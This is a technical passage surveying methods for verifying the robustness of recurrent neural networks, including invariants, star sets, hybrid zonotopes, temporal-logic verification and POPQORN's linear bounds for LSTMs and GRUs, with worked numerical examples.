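They then tested six larger networks that choose between 20 speakers. Each has about 220 units, mostly in ordinary feed-forward layers, and one or two recurrent layers of two, four or eight units. They ran 2,850 queries, covering 25 inputs per network at every length from 2 to 20 steps, and each query allowed every input number to change by up to 0.01. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of them (67%) with a median time of 5.39 seconds, and was inconclusive on the rest.

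The results depend heavily on the number of recurrent units. For the network with two units, the tool proved all 25 inputs robust at every length. For the one with eight, it proved all 25 robust at two steps, five at three steps and only two from four steps onwards.

One cause is the linear form of the invariant. Jacoby and colleagues observe that the linear bounds keep widening with time, while the real hidden values typically do not grow much. For example, let $a^{(t)} = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,a^{(t-1)} + x^{(t)})$ with inputs of at most 3. The state always stays below 6, because $0.5 \cdot 6 + 3 = 6$. But a bound $\alpha t$ must have a slope of at least 3 to cover the first step, so after 20 steps it allows values up to 60. A constant bound would work here, and Jacoby and colleagues name more expressive invariants as future work.

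The queries were also easier than certifying a real recording. First, each tested only whether the class with the second-highest score could overtake the top class, while a robustness certificate must exclude all 19 rivals. Second, each input was one vector repeated at every step, which suits the snapshot network because it has only one set of inputs for all time steps. Jacoby and colleagues explain that the input limits may also change linearly with time, or piecewise linearly if the user adds units to the network. A speech recording does not change in such a simple pattern, so describing its perturbation set exactly could need more units as the recording gets longer. Using one range wide enough for all frames would avoid this but include many sequences far from the original.

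### Star sets

Instead of guessing a bound on the hidden state, a verifier can compute the set of hidden states that are possible after each step. Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, do this with star sets, which they added to the verification tool NNV. A star set contains all points

$$c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_r v_r$$

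for which the coefficients $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_r$ satisfy a list of linear constraints. The centre $c$ and the vectors $v_i$ are fixed. Star sets can describe any bounded region that has flat sides and is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

The recurrent update is easy to apply to such sets. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes only $c$ and the $v_i$. Adding the contribution of a new frame appends that frame's coefficients and constraints to the existing ones. A ReLU whose input may be positive or negative splits the set in two. Points where the input is positive stay as they are, and for the rest the unit's value becomes 0.

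For example, the one-unit network from the previous section computes $a^{(t)} = \mathrm{ReLU}(a^{(t-1)} + 2x^{(t)})$ on the frames 1, −3 and 2, each of which may change by up to 1.2.

- At the first step, the pre-activation is $2 + 2.4\alpha_1$ with $\alpha_1$ between −1 and 1. It ranges from −0.4 to 4.4, so the set splits into an active and an inactive part.
- At the second step, the active part has the pre-activation $-4 + 2.4\alpha_1 + 2.4\alpha_2$. This can reach 0.8, so the part splits again. The inactive part stays at 0, which gives three sets in total.
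- At the third step, every pre-activation is positive, and the lowest possible value of the last hidden state is $4 - 2.4 = 1.6$.

The only rival class has a constant score of 1, so the classifier is robust. The result is exact because the coefficients record which inputs produced each state. For the same reason, a star set that violates the property describes the input sequences that caused the violation, and the method can return all counterexamples instead of just one.

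On the small speaker-recognition network, the exact method was on average about ten times faster than RNSVerify at 20 steps. The exact method's time varied widely between inputs, with a median of 0.18 seconds and an average of about 25 seconds, based on the individual times in Tran and colleagues' table. Two of the 25 inputs accounted for 87% of the total time, and the slower of these took 378 seconds and produced 4,181 sets.

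This calculation doesn't unroll the network, but the amount of computation still grows with the length of the sequence. Each frame adds its own coefficients, so 20 frames of 40 numbers give 800 coefficients. In the worst case, a network with $n$ hidden and $p$ output units produces on the order of $2^{Tn+p}$ sets after $T$ steps. The same exponential growth in ReLU states limits the unrolled version.

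### Approximate star sets and a dispute

To avoid the splitting, Tran and colleagues also offer an over-approximate version. If the input $z$ of a ReLU ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, they replace the output by a new variable $y$ with three constraints:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u}{u-l}(z - l).$$

Three linear constraints describe a triangle that contains the bent line of the ReLU, so each step needs only one star set. The method remains sound but may return "unknown". The bounds $l$ and $u$ on the ReLU's input come either from linear programs, which are slow but accurate, or from a quick estimate. The user chooses how many bounds the tool estimates.

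The table compares this version with RnnVerify at 20 steps, using accurate ranges for all units. Both tools ran on the networks of Jacoby and colleagues.

| Recurrent units | Proved by RnnVerify (of 25) | Average time | Proved with star sets (of 25) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 25 | 8.3 s | 9 | 92 s |
| 4 | 12 | 151 s | 25 | 0.13 s |
| 4 + 4 | 8 | 2.6 s | 21 | 509 s |
| 8 | 2 | 14 s | 17 | 11 s |

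Tran and colleagues say in their abstract that the over-approximate method is 100 to 5,000 times faster than the state of the art. That is true for some networks, but on the network with two layers of four units, the method took about 195 times as long as RnnVerify. With only estimated ranges, the time for that network fell to 0.43 seconds and the number of proofs fell to 12.

In the first row of the table, RnnVerify surprisingly proved more despite its cruder bounds. Tran and colleagues question whether its proofs are correct. Jacoby and colleagues had reported that the small network was robust for all 25 inputs at every length up to 20, but the exact star method found counterexamples for 12 inputs at 20 steps. When Tran and colleagues raised the permitted change from 0.01 to 1, RnnVerify still declared all 25 inputs robust.

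The results may conflict partly because Tran and colleagues ask whether the top class can change at all, whereas RnnVerify checked only the runner-up. This difference would also explain why the exact tool RNSVerify agreed with RnnVerify on every query in the original comparison. It is much harder to see how it would explain why RnnVerify still found robustness with a change of 1. Jacoby and colleagues themselves traced a few inconsistent results to numerical instability in the solvers. Running the network on the counterexamples and checking the runner-up's score would show whether the proofs were wrong. Until somebody does this, the figure of 1,919 proofs deserves caution, although the induction argument itself is sound.

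### Hybrid zonotopes and backward reachability

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks via Hybrid Zonotopes*, keep all the pieces in a single description. A hybrid zonotope is a set of the form

$$\left\{\, c + G^{c}\xi^{c} + G^{b}\xi^{b} \;:\; A^{c}\xi^{c} + A^{b}\xi^{b} = b \,\right\},$$

where each entry of $\xi^{c}$ can take any value between −1 and 1, and each entry of $\xi^{b}$ must be exactly −1 or 1. Each combination of the binary entries selects one flat-sided piece, so $N$ of them can represent up to $2^N$ pieces. A ReLU whose input range includes zero adds one binary variable, four continuous ones and three equations. The description therefore grows only in proportion to the number of such ReLUs. However, finding out whether the set touches an unsafe region requires a mixed-integer program, so the exponential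 worst case returns in the solver.

Zhang and Xu study closed loops, in which the network's output becomes its next input and only the initial state is uncertain. They compute the set of all pairs $(x_1, x_t)$ of an initial state and the state it leads to at time $t$. Restricting $x_1$ to the permitted initial states gives the forward reachable set, which contains every state the loop can reach at time $t$. Restricting $x_t$ to an unsafe region gives the backward reachable set, which contains every initial state that leads there. The backward direction usually takes more computation, because the pairs must cover the whole range of possible states rather than a small initial region. Zhang and Xu recommend the forward direction for proving safety and the backward direction for constructing unsafe runs when a proof fails.

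Zhang and Xu's main experiment models two carts with springs and dampers. A recurrent network with four units approximates the physics, and another with eight units approximates the controller. Over five steps, at most nine ReLUs could be in either state, so nine binary variables gave the exact sets. Users can also allow fewer binary variables, in which case the method treats the ReLUs with the largest triangles exactly and replaces the others with their triangles. Zhang and Xu don't report running times or compare their method with star sets, so it is unclear which scales better.

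### Properties without a time limit

Safety requirements often have no time limit. For example, a controller should keep a pole upright indefinitely, not just for eight steps. Linear temporal logic expresses such requirements with operators like "always" and "eventually". Hosseini and colleagues built a framework for the full logic, including nested statements such as "eventually the agent reaches a landmark and then stays there". They also prove that no algorithm can decide every question of this kind, so their tool sometimes has to return "unknown".

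For properties with a time limit, the 2025 framework starts from the encoding that Hosseini and Lomuscio introduced in 2023, which keeps the hidden state as a variable and links it to the previous step's hidden state. Ten steps then need ten copies of the recurrent update, while RNSVerify needs 55 because it unrolls the network again from the start for every action. The framework adds bound propagation, which computes ranges for all units step by step and so fixes many ReLU states before the solver starts.

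Bound propagation alone can be too crude. One of the paper's examples has two inputs between 0 and 1 and the update

$$z^{(t)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + z^{(t-1)}\right).$$

$z$ stays at 0 because $x_2 - x_1$ is never greater than $x_1 + x_2$, but intervals allow it to rise by 1 at every step. The tool therefore runs bound propagation first and passes the undecided cases to the exact solver.

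Hosseini and colleagues compared the three encodings on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, with a recurrent network of two layers of 32 units. The property was that the lander's tilt stays below a given angle after $t$ steps. With a limit of $\pi/30$, the times in seconds were:

| Steps | RNSVerify | 2023 encoding | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 414 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,649 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
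| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392 | 396 |

The reported gain over the 2023 encoding is around an order of magnitude for longer runs. At ten steps, the measured gain is a factor of 3.5 to 4 for all three angles tested.

To prove that a property always holds, the tool looks for an invariant in one of two ways. It can collect the states reached at each step until another step adds no new ones, or it can start from every conceivable state and check whether all of them satisfy the property after a few steps. If they do, it only has to check the first few steps of the real system. In Cart Pole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, the tool proved within 12 seconds that a network with two layers of 16 units keeps the pole within the limits forever. The proof applies to a piecewise-linear approximation of the physics.

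The search is less reliable for a single layer of 32 units. The tool proved the tightest angle limit, $\pi/40$, in 41 seconds but timed out on two of the looser limits, even though they follow from the tightest one.

The tool tries to refute "eventually" by searching for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal. If the environment and the hidden state are both the same as before, the run can repeat the loop forever. But the algorithm as printed reports a lasso whenever the sets of possible states at two different times overlap, which can happen even when no single run repeats a state. For example, a counter that starts at 0 or 1 and increases by one at each step can have the value 1 at time 0 or at time 1, but only in different runs. A correct check must require that a single run visits the same state twice, which the solver's constraints can express.

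### Do these methods handle LSTMs?

None of the methods so far has been shown to verify an LSTM. Jacoby et al. and Tran et al. leave LSTMs and GRUs to future work. Zhang and Xu write that approximations would extend their method to other activation functions, but they test only ReLU networks, as do Hosseini et al.

| Method | Largest recurrent part tested | Longest run tested | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
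| RnnVerify | 8 units | 20 steps (180 on a smaller network) | Completeness; simple input patterns only |
| Star sets | 8 units | 20 steps | Speed if exact, completeness if approximate |
| Hybrid zonotopes | 12 units | 5 steps | Speed if exact, completeness if approximate |
| Temporal logic framework | 64 units | 10 steps in Lunar Lander; unlimited in Cart Pole | A guaranteed answer when there is no time limit |

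The gate products are the obstacle. A star set stays a star set under a linear map, but multiplying two varying quantities makes its flat sides curved, so the verifier would have to enclose the result in a larger set at every gate.

The invariant method looks easier to transfer to LSTMs, since it needs a verifier for only one LSTM update. Every LSTM satisfies a linear invariant in which a cell state that starts at 0 cannot exceed $t$ in size after $t$ steps. This holds because the forget gate never enlarges the old cell state and the new content $i \odot g$ is always smaller than 1 in size. But the bound ignores the learned weights and the input, so it is far too loose for most robustness proofs. A tighter one would require sound bounds on the gate products, which is the problem the polyhedral LSTM verifiers address.

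### Learning an automaton

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2021), in *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, verify a network without using its internal formulas. Their networks read symbols from a finite alphabet and accept or reject each sequence. A learning algorithm runs the network on chosen sequences and uses the results to build a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states that changes state according to each symbol it reads. Standard model-checking tools can then check whether the automaton satisfies the required property for sequences of every length.

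If the automaton violates the property, the procedure runs the offending sequence through the network. If the network also violates the property, the sequence is a counterexample. Otherwise the automaton was wrong, and the learner corrects it. If the automaton satisfies the property, the procedure compares it with the network on random sequences. The procedure needs only the network's outputs, so it works for LSTMs and GRUs as well as for ReLU networks.

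However, a positive result from random testing is statistical. Suppose that at least 1% of randomly drawn sequences would reveal an error. Then the chance that $n$ independent draws reveal no error is at most $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at $n = 299$. So 299 successful tests justify 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, under the distribution used for the draws. This is weaker than a robustness certificate, because an attacker doesn't draw sequences at random and can succeed even if only one sequence in a million is harmful.

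## How does Ko et al.'s POPQORN bound the output of an RNN or LSTM?

POPQORN (Propagated-output Quantified Robustness for RNNs) certifies vanilla RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs. Ko and colleagues apply linear relaxation and backsubstitution to the whole sequence to bound every class score between two linear functions of the input frames. A short formula then gives the extreme values of these functions over an $\ell_p$ ball. The method is sound, so its guarantee covers every sequence in the perturbation set, but it is incomplete, so it can fail to certify an input that is robust.

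(Ko and colleagues call each time step a layer. Their "2-layer" RNN is a single recurrent update that reads two frames.)

### Lines for a vanilla RNN

Suppose the verifier already knows that the pre-activation $y$ of some unit lies between $l$ and $u$. It then chooses two lines that enclose the activation function over that range:

$$\alpha_L\, y + \beta_L \;\le\; \varphi(y) \;\le\; \alpha_U\, y + \beta_U \qquad \text{for } l \le y \le u.$$

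For tanh, the verifier can choose the lines based on the shape of the curve. To the right of zero the curve flattens out, so the chord between the two ends of the range lies below it and every tangent lies above it. These positions are reversed to the left of zero. If the range includes zero, the verifier can often use a line that meets the curve at one end of the range and is tangent to it on the other side of zero.

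Each class score is a weighted sum of the last hidden states, $F_j = \sum_r w_r\,\varphi(y_r) + b^F_j$. To bound it from above, the verifier needs an upper bound on every term. If the weight $w_r$ is positive, it uses the upper line. If $w_r$ is negative, it uses the lower line, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. For example, if $\varphi(y_r)$ is at least 0.3 and the weight is −2, the term is at most −0.6. With $\alpha_r$ and $\beta_r$ for the slope and intercept of the line chosen for unit $r$,

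$$F_j \;\le\; \sum_r w_r\alpha_r\, y_r + \sum_r w_r\beta_r + b^F_j.$$

The right-hand side no longer contains the activation function of the last step. The pre-activations $y_r$ are linear in the last frame $x^{(m)}$ and the previous hidden state $a^{(m-1)}$, so the verifier substitutes their definition. This gives a weighted sum of the hidden states at step $m-1$, which has the same form as the original score, and the verifier repeats the procedure until it reaches the initial state.

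Let the row vector $w^{(k)}$ hold the weights that have accumulated on the hidden state $a^{(k)}$, and let $\alpha^{(k)}$ and $\beta^{(k)}$ hold the chosen slopes and intercepts at step $k$. The backward pass is then

$$w^{(m)} = W^{Fa}_{j,:}, \qquad \Lambda^{(k)} = w^{(k)} \odot \alpha^{(k)}, \qquad w^{(k-1)} = \Lambda^{(k)} W^{aa},$$

and it ends with a linear upper bound on the score:

$$F_j(X) \;\le\; w^{(0)}a^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{m}\left(\Lambda^{(k)}W^{ax}x^{(k)} + \Lambda^{(k)}b^{a} + w^{(k)}\beta^{(k)}\right) + b^F_j.$$

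(In the paper each line has the form $\alpha(y+\beta)$, which changes only how the constants look.)

The verifier chooses a line based on the accumulated weight $w^{(k)}_r$, which combines all the paths from a unit to the score. A unit may raise the score through one unit of the next step and lower it through another. The verifier adds these effects before choosing a line, so opposite effects partly cancel. For the lower bound on a score, it runs a separate backward pass with the roles of the lines swapped.

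### The largest value over the ball

The linear bound still depends on the frames, and the verifier needs its largest value over all permitted perturbations. Write frame $k$ as $x_0^{(k)} + \delta^{(k)}$, where $\delta^{(k)}$ is a change of size at most $\varepsilon$. If $c$ is the row of coefficients in front of that frame, the change adds $c\,\delta^{(k)}$ to the bound. Hölder's inequality limits this to

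$$c\,\delta^{(k)} \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\|c\|_q, \qquad \text{where } \tfrac{1}{p} + \tfrac{1}{q} = 1.$$

Take $c = (3, -4)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

- With $p = \infty$, both numbers may change by 0.1. The worst change is $(0.1, -0.1)$, which adds $0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7$. This is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, so $q = 1$.
- With $p = 2$, the worst change points in the direction of $c$ and adds $0.1 \cdot \sqrt{9 + 16} = 0.5$.
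- With $p = 1$, the worst change spends the whole allowance on the larger coefficient and adds 0.4, so $q = \infty$.

Applied to every frame, the inequality gives Ko and colleagues' closed-form bound:

$$\overline{F}_j = w^{(0)}a^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{m}\left(\Lambda^{(k)}W^{ax}x_0^{(k)} + \varepsilon\,\big\|\Lambda^{(k)}W^{ax}\big\|_q + \Lambda^{(k)}b^{a} + w^{(k)}\beta^{(k)}\right) + b^F_j.$$

The corresponding lower bound $\underline{F}_j$ uses the weights and intercepts from its own backward pass and subtracts the norm terms. Hölder's inequality adds no error, because for every $p$ some permitted change reaches the limit and each frame can change independently. $\overline{F}_j$ is therefore the true maximum of the linear function, and all the looseness comes from the bounding lines.

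### Where the ranges come from

The lines are valid only over the range for which the verifier drew them, so the verifier has to find the ranges of all pre-activations before it can bound a score. It finds them in order, from the first time step to the last.

At the first step, the initial hidden state is fixed, so each pre-activation is a linear function of the first frame and Hölder's inequality gives its exact range. The verifier uses these ranges to draw the lines for step 1. At step 2, it treats each pre-activation like a class score and runs the backward pass through step 1, once for each end of the range. It uses the resulting ranges to draw the lines for step 2, then bounds the pre-activations at step 3 by passing back through steps 2 and 1. It bounds the class scores last.

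This repeated work takes more computation than carrying intervals forwards. With $s$ hidden units, the ranges at step $k$ require $2s$ backward passes through $k-1$ steps each. Over $m$ steps, this makes $s\,m(m-1)$ substitutions. With 32 units, that is 384 for 4 frames and 5,824 for 14 frames. Matrix multiplication handles all the units of a step together. The number of substitutions grows with the square of the sequence length, whereas the number of possible ReLU states in an unrolled network grows exponentially.

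### A worked example

A small network shows what the backward pass gains over intervals. It reads two frames, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each a single number. At the first step, two tanh units read $x_1$ with weights 1 and 0.5. At the second step, an output unit computes $\tanh(D)$ with

$$D = \tanh(x_1) - \tanh(0.5\,x_1) + x_2,$$

and the sign of the output is the class. (This is a vanilla RNN with three hidden units if the output unit also runs at the first step and nothing uses its result.) Since tanh keeps the sign of its input, the class is positive whenever $D$ is positive. The task is to prove this for $x_1$ between 0.2 and 0.8, with $x_2$ fixed at 0.

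With intervals, $\tanh(x_1)$ is at least 0.197 and $\tanh(0.5\,x_1)$ is at most 0.380. The difference is therefore at least −0.183, which proves nothing.

POPQORN instead looks for a linear lower bound on $D$. The weight in front of $\tanh(x_1)$ is positive, so this term needs a line below the curve. The range lies to the right of zero, and the chord between its ends gives

$$\tanh(x_1) \;\ge\; 0.778\,x_1 + 0.042.$$

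The weight in front of $\tanh(0.5\,x_1)$ is −1, so this term needs a line above the curve. The tangent at $x_1 = 0.5$ gives

$$\tanh(0.5\,x_1) \;\le\; 0.470\,x_1 + 0.010.$$

Subtracting the two lines leaves

$$D \;\ge\; 0.308\,x_1 + 0.032.$$

The bound is smallest on the range at $x_1 = 0.2$, where it is about 0.093. This is positive, so the class is proved. The exact minimum of $D$, also at $x_1 = 0.2$, is about 0.098. The chord touches the curve there, so the whole gap comes from the tangent, which is about 0.004 too high at that end.

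As in the toy classifier with one tanh unit, intervals combine two worst cases that cannot occur together, here $x_1 = 0.2$ for one unit and $x_1 = 0.8$ for the other. The backward pass keeps $x_1$ as a variable until both lines appear in the same expression, where the slope of 0.470 cancels most of the slope of 0.778. The lines improve the bound only because of this cancellation. If the verifier took the minimum of the chord and the maximum of the tangent separately, it would get $0.197 - 0.386 = -0.189$, slightly worse than the interval result.

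In a longer network, the same calculation would give the range for the next pair of lines. With a tangent above $\tanh(x_1)$ and a chord below $\tanh(0.5\,x_1)$, the verifier also computes an upper bound of 0.318 on $D$. The range from 0.093 to 0.318 is less than a third as wide as the interval range from −0.183 to 0.564. It also lies entirely to the right of zero, on a part of the tanh curve that is almost straight, so the next lines would fit closely.

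### Why an LSTM needs planes

The backward pass works because replacing an activation with a line keeps the expression linear. But if the verifier replaces $\sigma(v)$ in a gate product $\sigma(v)\,z$ with a line $\alpha v + \beta$, the result is $\alpha vz + \beta z$, which is not linear because $v$ and $z$ both vary. Substituting earlier states into it would produce expressions of higher and higher degree, and Hölder's inequality for linear functions would no longer apply. In addition, an upper line for $\sigma(v)$ gives an upper bound on $\sigma(v)\,z$ only when $z$ is positive, but a cell state can have either sign within the same perturbation set.

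Ko and colleagues therefore bound each product as a single function of two variables. Let $R$ be the rectangle of all pairs $(v, z)$ with $l_v \le v \le u_v$ and $l_z \le z \le u_z$. The bounding planes for the product $\sigma(v)\,z$ are two linear functions with

$$\alpha_L v + \beta_L z + \gamma_L \;\le\; \sigma(v)\,z \;\le\; \alpha_U v + \beta_U z + \gamma_U \qquad \text{for all } (v,z) \text{ in } R.$$

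The definition for the product $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$ is the same, except that $\tanh(z)$ replaces $z$ in the middle. The planes are still linear in $z$ itself, so the backward pass can continue through $z$.

Such planes always exist, because a continuous function has a largest and a smallest value on a closed rectangle, and the horizontal planes at these two heights satisfy the definition. But horizontal planes, like intervals, discard all information about how the product depends on $v$ and $z$.

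Tilting the planes recovers some of it. Take $\sigma(v)\,z$ with both variables between −1 and 1. The horizontal planes are at −0.731 and 0.731, so they are 1.462 apart. A better pair follows from writing the product as $0.5z + (\sigma(v) - 0.5)\,z$. The second term never exceeds 0.231 in size, because $\sigma(v)$ lies between 0.269 and 0.731, and so

$$0.5z - 0.231 \;\le\; \sigma(v)\,z \;\le\; 0.5z + 0.231.$$

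These planes are only 0.462 apart, and no other upper plane has a lower average height over this square. A plane's average height over a rectangle is its height at the centre. The product is 0.731 at the corner $(1, 1)$ and −0.269 at the opposite corner $(-1, -1)$. An upper plane must be at least this high at both corners, so its height at the centre, halfway between them, must be at least 0.231.

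### Finding a valid plane

The square was easy because of its symmetry. For an arbitrary rectangle, Ko and colleagues formulate the choice of each plane as a constrained optimisation problem and solve it by gradient descent, which improves the plane through many small adjustments. (Later verifiers use linear programming for this.) The constraint is that the plane stays on the correct side of the surface over the whole rectangle. With the average gap as the measure of tightness, the problem for an upper plane above a product $f(v,z)$ is

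$$\min_{\alpha,\beta,\gamma}\; \operatorname*{average}_{(v,z)\in R}\left(\alpha v + \beta z + \gamma - f(v,z)\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha v + \beta z + \gamma \ge f(v,z) \;\text{ for all } (v,z) \in R.$$

If the surface rises above the plane anywhere in the rectangle, even slightly, the verifier could certify an input whose classification an attacker can change. Checking a grid of sample points is not enough to rule this out, because the surface might rise above the plane between them.

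One way to satisfy the constraint exactly is to let gradient descent choose only the slopes $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and then to calculate the lowest valid intercept:

$$\gamma = \max_{(v,z)\in R}\left(f(v,z) - \alpha v - \beta z\right).$$

Every plane produced in this way is valid. A search that stops too early then gives a looser bound but never a false certificate.

This maximum requires checking only a few points. For $f = \sigma(v)\,z$, the expression in the brackets is linear in $z$ once $v$ is fixed, so its maximum lies on one of the two edges where $z = l_z$ or $z = u_z$. Along such an edge, the maximum is either at a corner or at a point where the slope is zero, which means

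$$z\,\sigma(v)\left(1 - \sigma(v)\right) = \alpha.$$

This is a quadratic equation in $\sigma(v)$, with at most two solutions unless the expression is constant along the edge.

For $f = \sigma(v)\tanh(z)$, the maximum can also lie inside the rectangle. There, both partial derivatives must be zero. With $s = \sigma(v)$ and $t = \tanh(z)$, this gives

$$s(1-s)\,t = \alpha, \qquad s\,(1-t^2) = \beta.$$

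Eliminating $s$ leaves a polynomial equation of degree four in $t$, so the verifier has to check at most four interior points, plus the corners and the points on the edges where the slope is zero. Ryou and colleagues also list the underlying principle, Fermat's theorem on stationary points, as part of their method. The verifier should add a small margin to the intercept to cover rounding errors.

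Certifying an LSTM takes a lot of computation, in large part because it requires so many planes. Each product has its own ranges, so it needs its own upper and lower plane. An LSTM with 32 hidden units and 14 frames has 1,344 products, so a single input at a single value of $\varepsilon$ can require 2,688 optimisation problems. A different $\varepsilon$ changes the ranges, so POPQORN has to compute all these planes again.

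### One LSTM step

The backward pass through an LSTM has to track two vectors, because both the hidden state and the cell state carry information from one step to the next. Suppose it has reached step $k$ with accumulated weights $w^{a}$ on the hidden state $a^{(k)}$ and $w^{c}$ on the cell state $c^{(k)}$. At the last step, $w^{a}$ is the row $W^{Fa}_{j,:}$ of output weights and $w^{c}$ is zero. Let $y^{i}$, $y^{f}$, $y^{g}$ and $y^{o}$ be the pre-activations at this step, which are the inputs to the sigmoid and tanh functions in the LSTM equations. The superscripts $oc$, $fc$ and $ig$ indicate which product a plane belongs to. The verifier computes an upper bound as follows.

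1. It replaces each entry of the hidden state, $\sigma(y^{o})\tanh(c^{(k)})$, by a plane in $y^{o}$ and $c^{(k)}$. It takes the upper plane where $w^{a}$ is positive and the lower plane where it is negative.
2. This plane puts additional weight on the cell state. The total becomes $\tilde{w}^{c} = w^{c} + w^{a} \odot \beta^{oc}$.
3. The cell state is the sum of two products, $\sigma(y^{f})\,c^{(k-1)}$ and $\sigma(y^{i})\tanh(y^{g})$. The verifier replaces both by planes and chooses between upper and lower according to the sign of $\tilde{w}^{c}$.
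4. Only the four pre-activations and the old cell state remain. The verifier replaces each pre-activation by its definition, which is linear in the frame $x^{(k)}$ and the old hidden state $a^{(k-1)}$.

After these replacements, the row of weights in front of the frame $x^{(k)}$ is

$$\tilde{W}^{x(k)} = \lambda^{o}W^{ox} + \lambda^{f}W^{fx} + \lambda^{i}W^{ix} + \lambda^{g}W^{gx},$$

where the weights on the four pre-activations are

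$$\lambda^{o} = w^{a}\odot\alpha^{oc}, \quad \lambda^{f} = \tilde{w}^{c}\odot\alpha^{fc}, \quad \lambda^{i} = \tilde{w}^{c}\odot\alpha^{ig}, \quad \lambda^{g} = \tilde{w}^{c}\odot\beta^{ig}.$$

The new weights on $a^{(k-1)}$ have the same form, with $W^{oa}$, $W^{fa}$, $W^{ia}$ and $W^{ga}$ as the matrices. The new weights on $c^{(k-1)}$ are $\tilde{w}^{c}\odot\beta^{fc}$. The verifier then continues at step $k-1$ with these weights. When it reaches the start of the sequence, it applies Hölder's inequality, which adds $\varepsilon\|\tilde{W}^{x(k)}\|_q$ for each frame. The closed form is the same as for a vanilla RNN, with one extra term for the initial cell state.

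The single row $\tilde{W}^{x(k)}$ combines the frame's effects through all three gates and the candidate content. If a change to the frame opens the output gate but lowers the cell state, the two effects can offset each other before the verifier computes the worst case.

A numerical example is an LSTM with a single unit that reads one frame $x$ between −0.5 and 0.5 and starts with hidden state 0 and cell state 1. Its pre-activations are $y^{f} = 0$, $y^{i} = x$, $y^{g} = -x$ and $y^{o} = 2x$. The true class's score is the new hidden state, and the only other class has a constant score of 0.1.

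The forget gate is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, so 0.5 of the old cell state survives. For the product $\sigma(y^{i})\tanh(y^{g})$, the planes $0.462\,y^{g} - 0.057$ and $0.462\,y^{g} + 0.057$ are valid over the square from −0.5 to 0.5. Since $y^{g} = -x$, the new cell state satisfies

$$0.443 - 0.462x \;\le\; c \;\le\; 0.557 - 0.462x,$$

and therefore lies between 0.212 and 0.788. This gives the rectangle for the output product, in which $y^{o}$ ranges from −1 to 1. A valid lower plane over this rectangle is

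$$\sigma(y^{o})\tanh(c) \;\ge\; 0.0483\,y^{o} + 0.2094\,c + 0.0585.$$

The weight on $c$ is positive, so the verifier inserts the lower bound on the cell state, and it replaces $y^{o}$ by $2x$. The output gate contributes a slope of about 0.097 in $x$, and the cell state contributes about −0.097. These slopes almost cancel, leaving a lower bound of about 0.151 for every permitted $x$, close to the exact minimum of about 0.153. The true class's score is therefore always above the rival's 0.1. Interval arithmetic would multiply the lowest output gate value by the lowest cell state value and give only $0.269 \cdot 0.209 = 0.056$, which is too low to prove this.

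In the example, the lower plane for the output product is the plane through three corners of the surface, leaving out the corner where both $y^{o}$ and $c$ are largest, lowered by slightly more than 0.0015. Before it is lowered, the plane is on or below the surface at all four corners, but it is not a valid lower bound. The sigmoid curve runs below its chord for negative inputs, so the plane is about 0.0015 too high near $y^{o} = -0.57$ and $c = 0.212$.

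Planes lose precision for a different reason than lines do: they must hold over a whole rectangle, even when the inputs can reach only part of it. In this LSTM, $y^{g}$ is always $-y^{i}$, so only pairs on one diagonal of the square can occur. Because the planes still cover the full square, the upper limit on the cell state is 0.788, while its true maximum is 0.674.

### What changes for a GRU

A GRU has no separate cell state. In a common form, its update is

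$$a^{(k)} = \left(1 - \sigma(y^{u})\right)\odot\tanh(y^{n}) + \sigma(y^{u})\odot a^{(k-1)},$$

where the update gate $\sigma(y^{u})$ mixes the old hidden state with new content. Because $1 - \sigma(y^{u}) = \sigma(-y^{u})$, both products have the shapes that already occur in an LSTM, and the same kinds of planes apply.

A GRU differs from an LSTM in its new content, whose pre-activation $y^{n}$ contains another gate product, $\sigma(y^{r})\odot a^{(k-1)}$, in which a reset gate controls how much of the old state enters. After replacing the outer products with planes, the verifier therefore has to apply planes again inside $y^{n}$ before it reaches the previous step. It also has to bound this nested product before it can bound $y^{n}$. The final formula has the same form as for an LSTM but without the term for the initial cell state. Ko and colleagues derive the GRU bounds, but none of the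 paper's three main experiments certifies a GRU.

Bounding the two outer products separately also discards the fact that each entry of the new hidden state is a weighted average of the old entry and the new content, so it must lie between them. Two independent planes do not enforce this, because one may correspond to a nearly open update gate and the other to a nearly closed one.

### Searching for the certified radius

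All these bounds hold for one value of $\varepsilon$, which appears in the formula's norm terms and also determines the ranges, and therefore every line and plane. In the binary search for the certified radius, Ko and colleagues therefore recompute all the bounds at each trial value and check whether $\underline{F}_j$ exceeds $\overline{F}_i$ for every rival class $i$. They set a maximum number of trials.

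Suppose the original input to the two-frame tanh network above is $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0$, and both frames can change by up to $\varepsilon$. A search that starts at 0.2, with the same choice of chord and tangent, runs as follows.

| $\varepsilon$ | Lower bound on $D$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.060 | not proved |
| 0.1 | 0.082 | proved |
| 0.15 | 0.012 | proved |
| 0.175 | −0.024 | not proved |
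| 0.1625 | −0.006 | not proved |
| 0.15625 | 0.003 | proved |

Further trials approach 0.158. The true minimum perturbation, at which $D$ reaches zero, is about 0.159.

The search returns the largest $\varepsilon$ for which the verifier proved robustness, not the midpoint of the last interval, so the returned radius always has a proof. True robustness can only decrease as $\varepsilon$ grows, but the verifier might fail at one value and succeed at a slightly larger one, because the quality of the planes depends on how well gradient descent worked. In that case the search may stop at a smaller radius than necessary.

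The search can also treat each rival class $i$ separately, which gives a targeted radius within which no perturbation makes the network score $i$ above the true class. The untargeted certified radius is the smallest of these radii, since an attacker can aim for any class.

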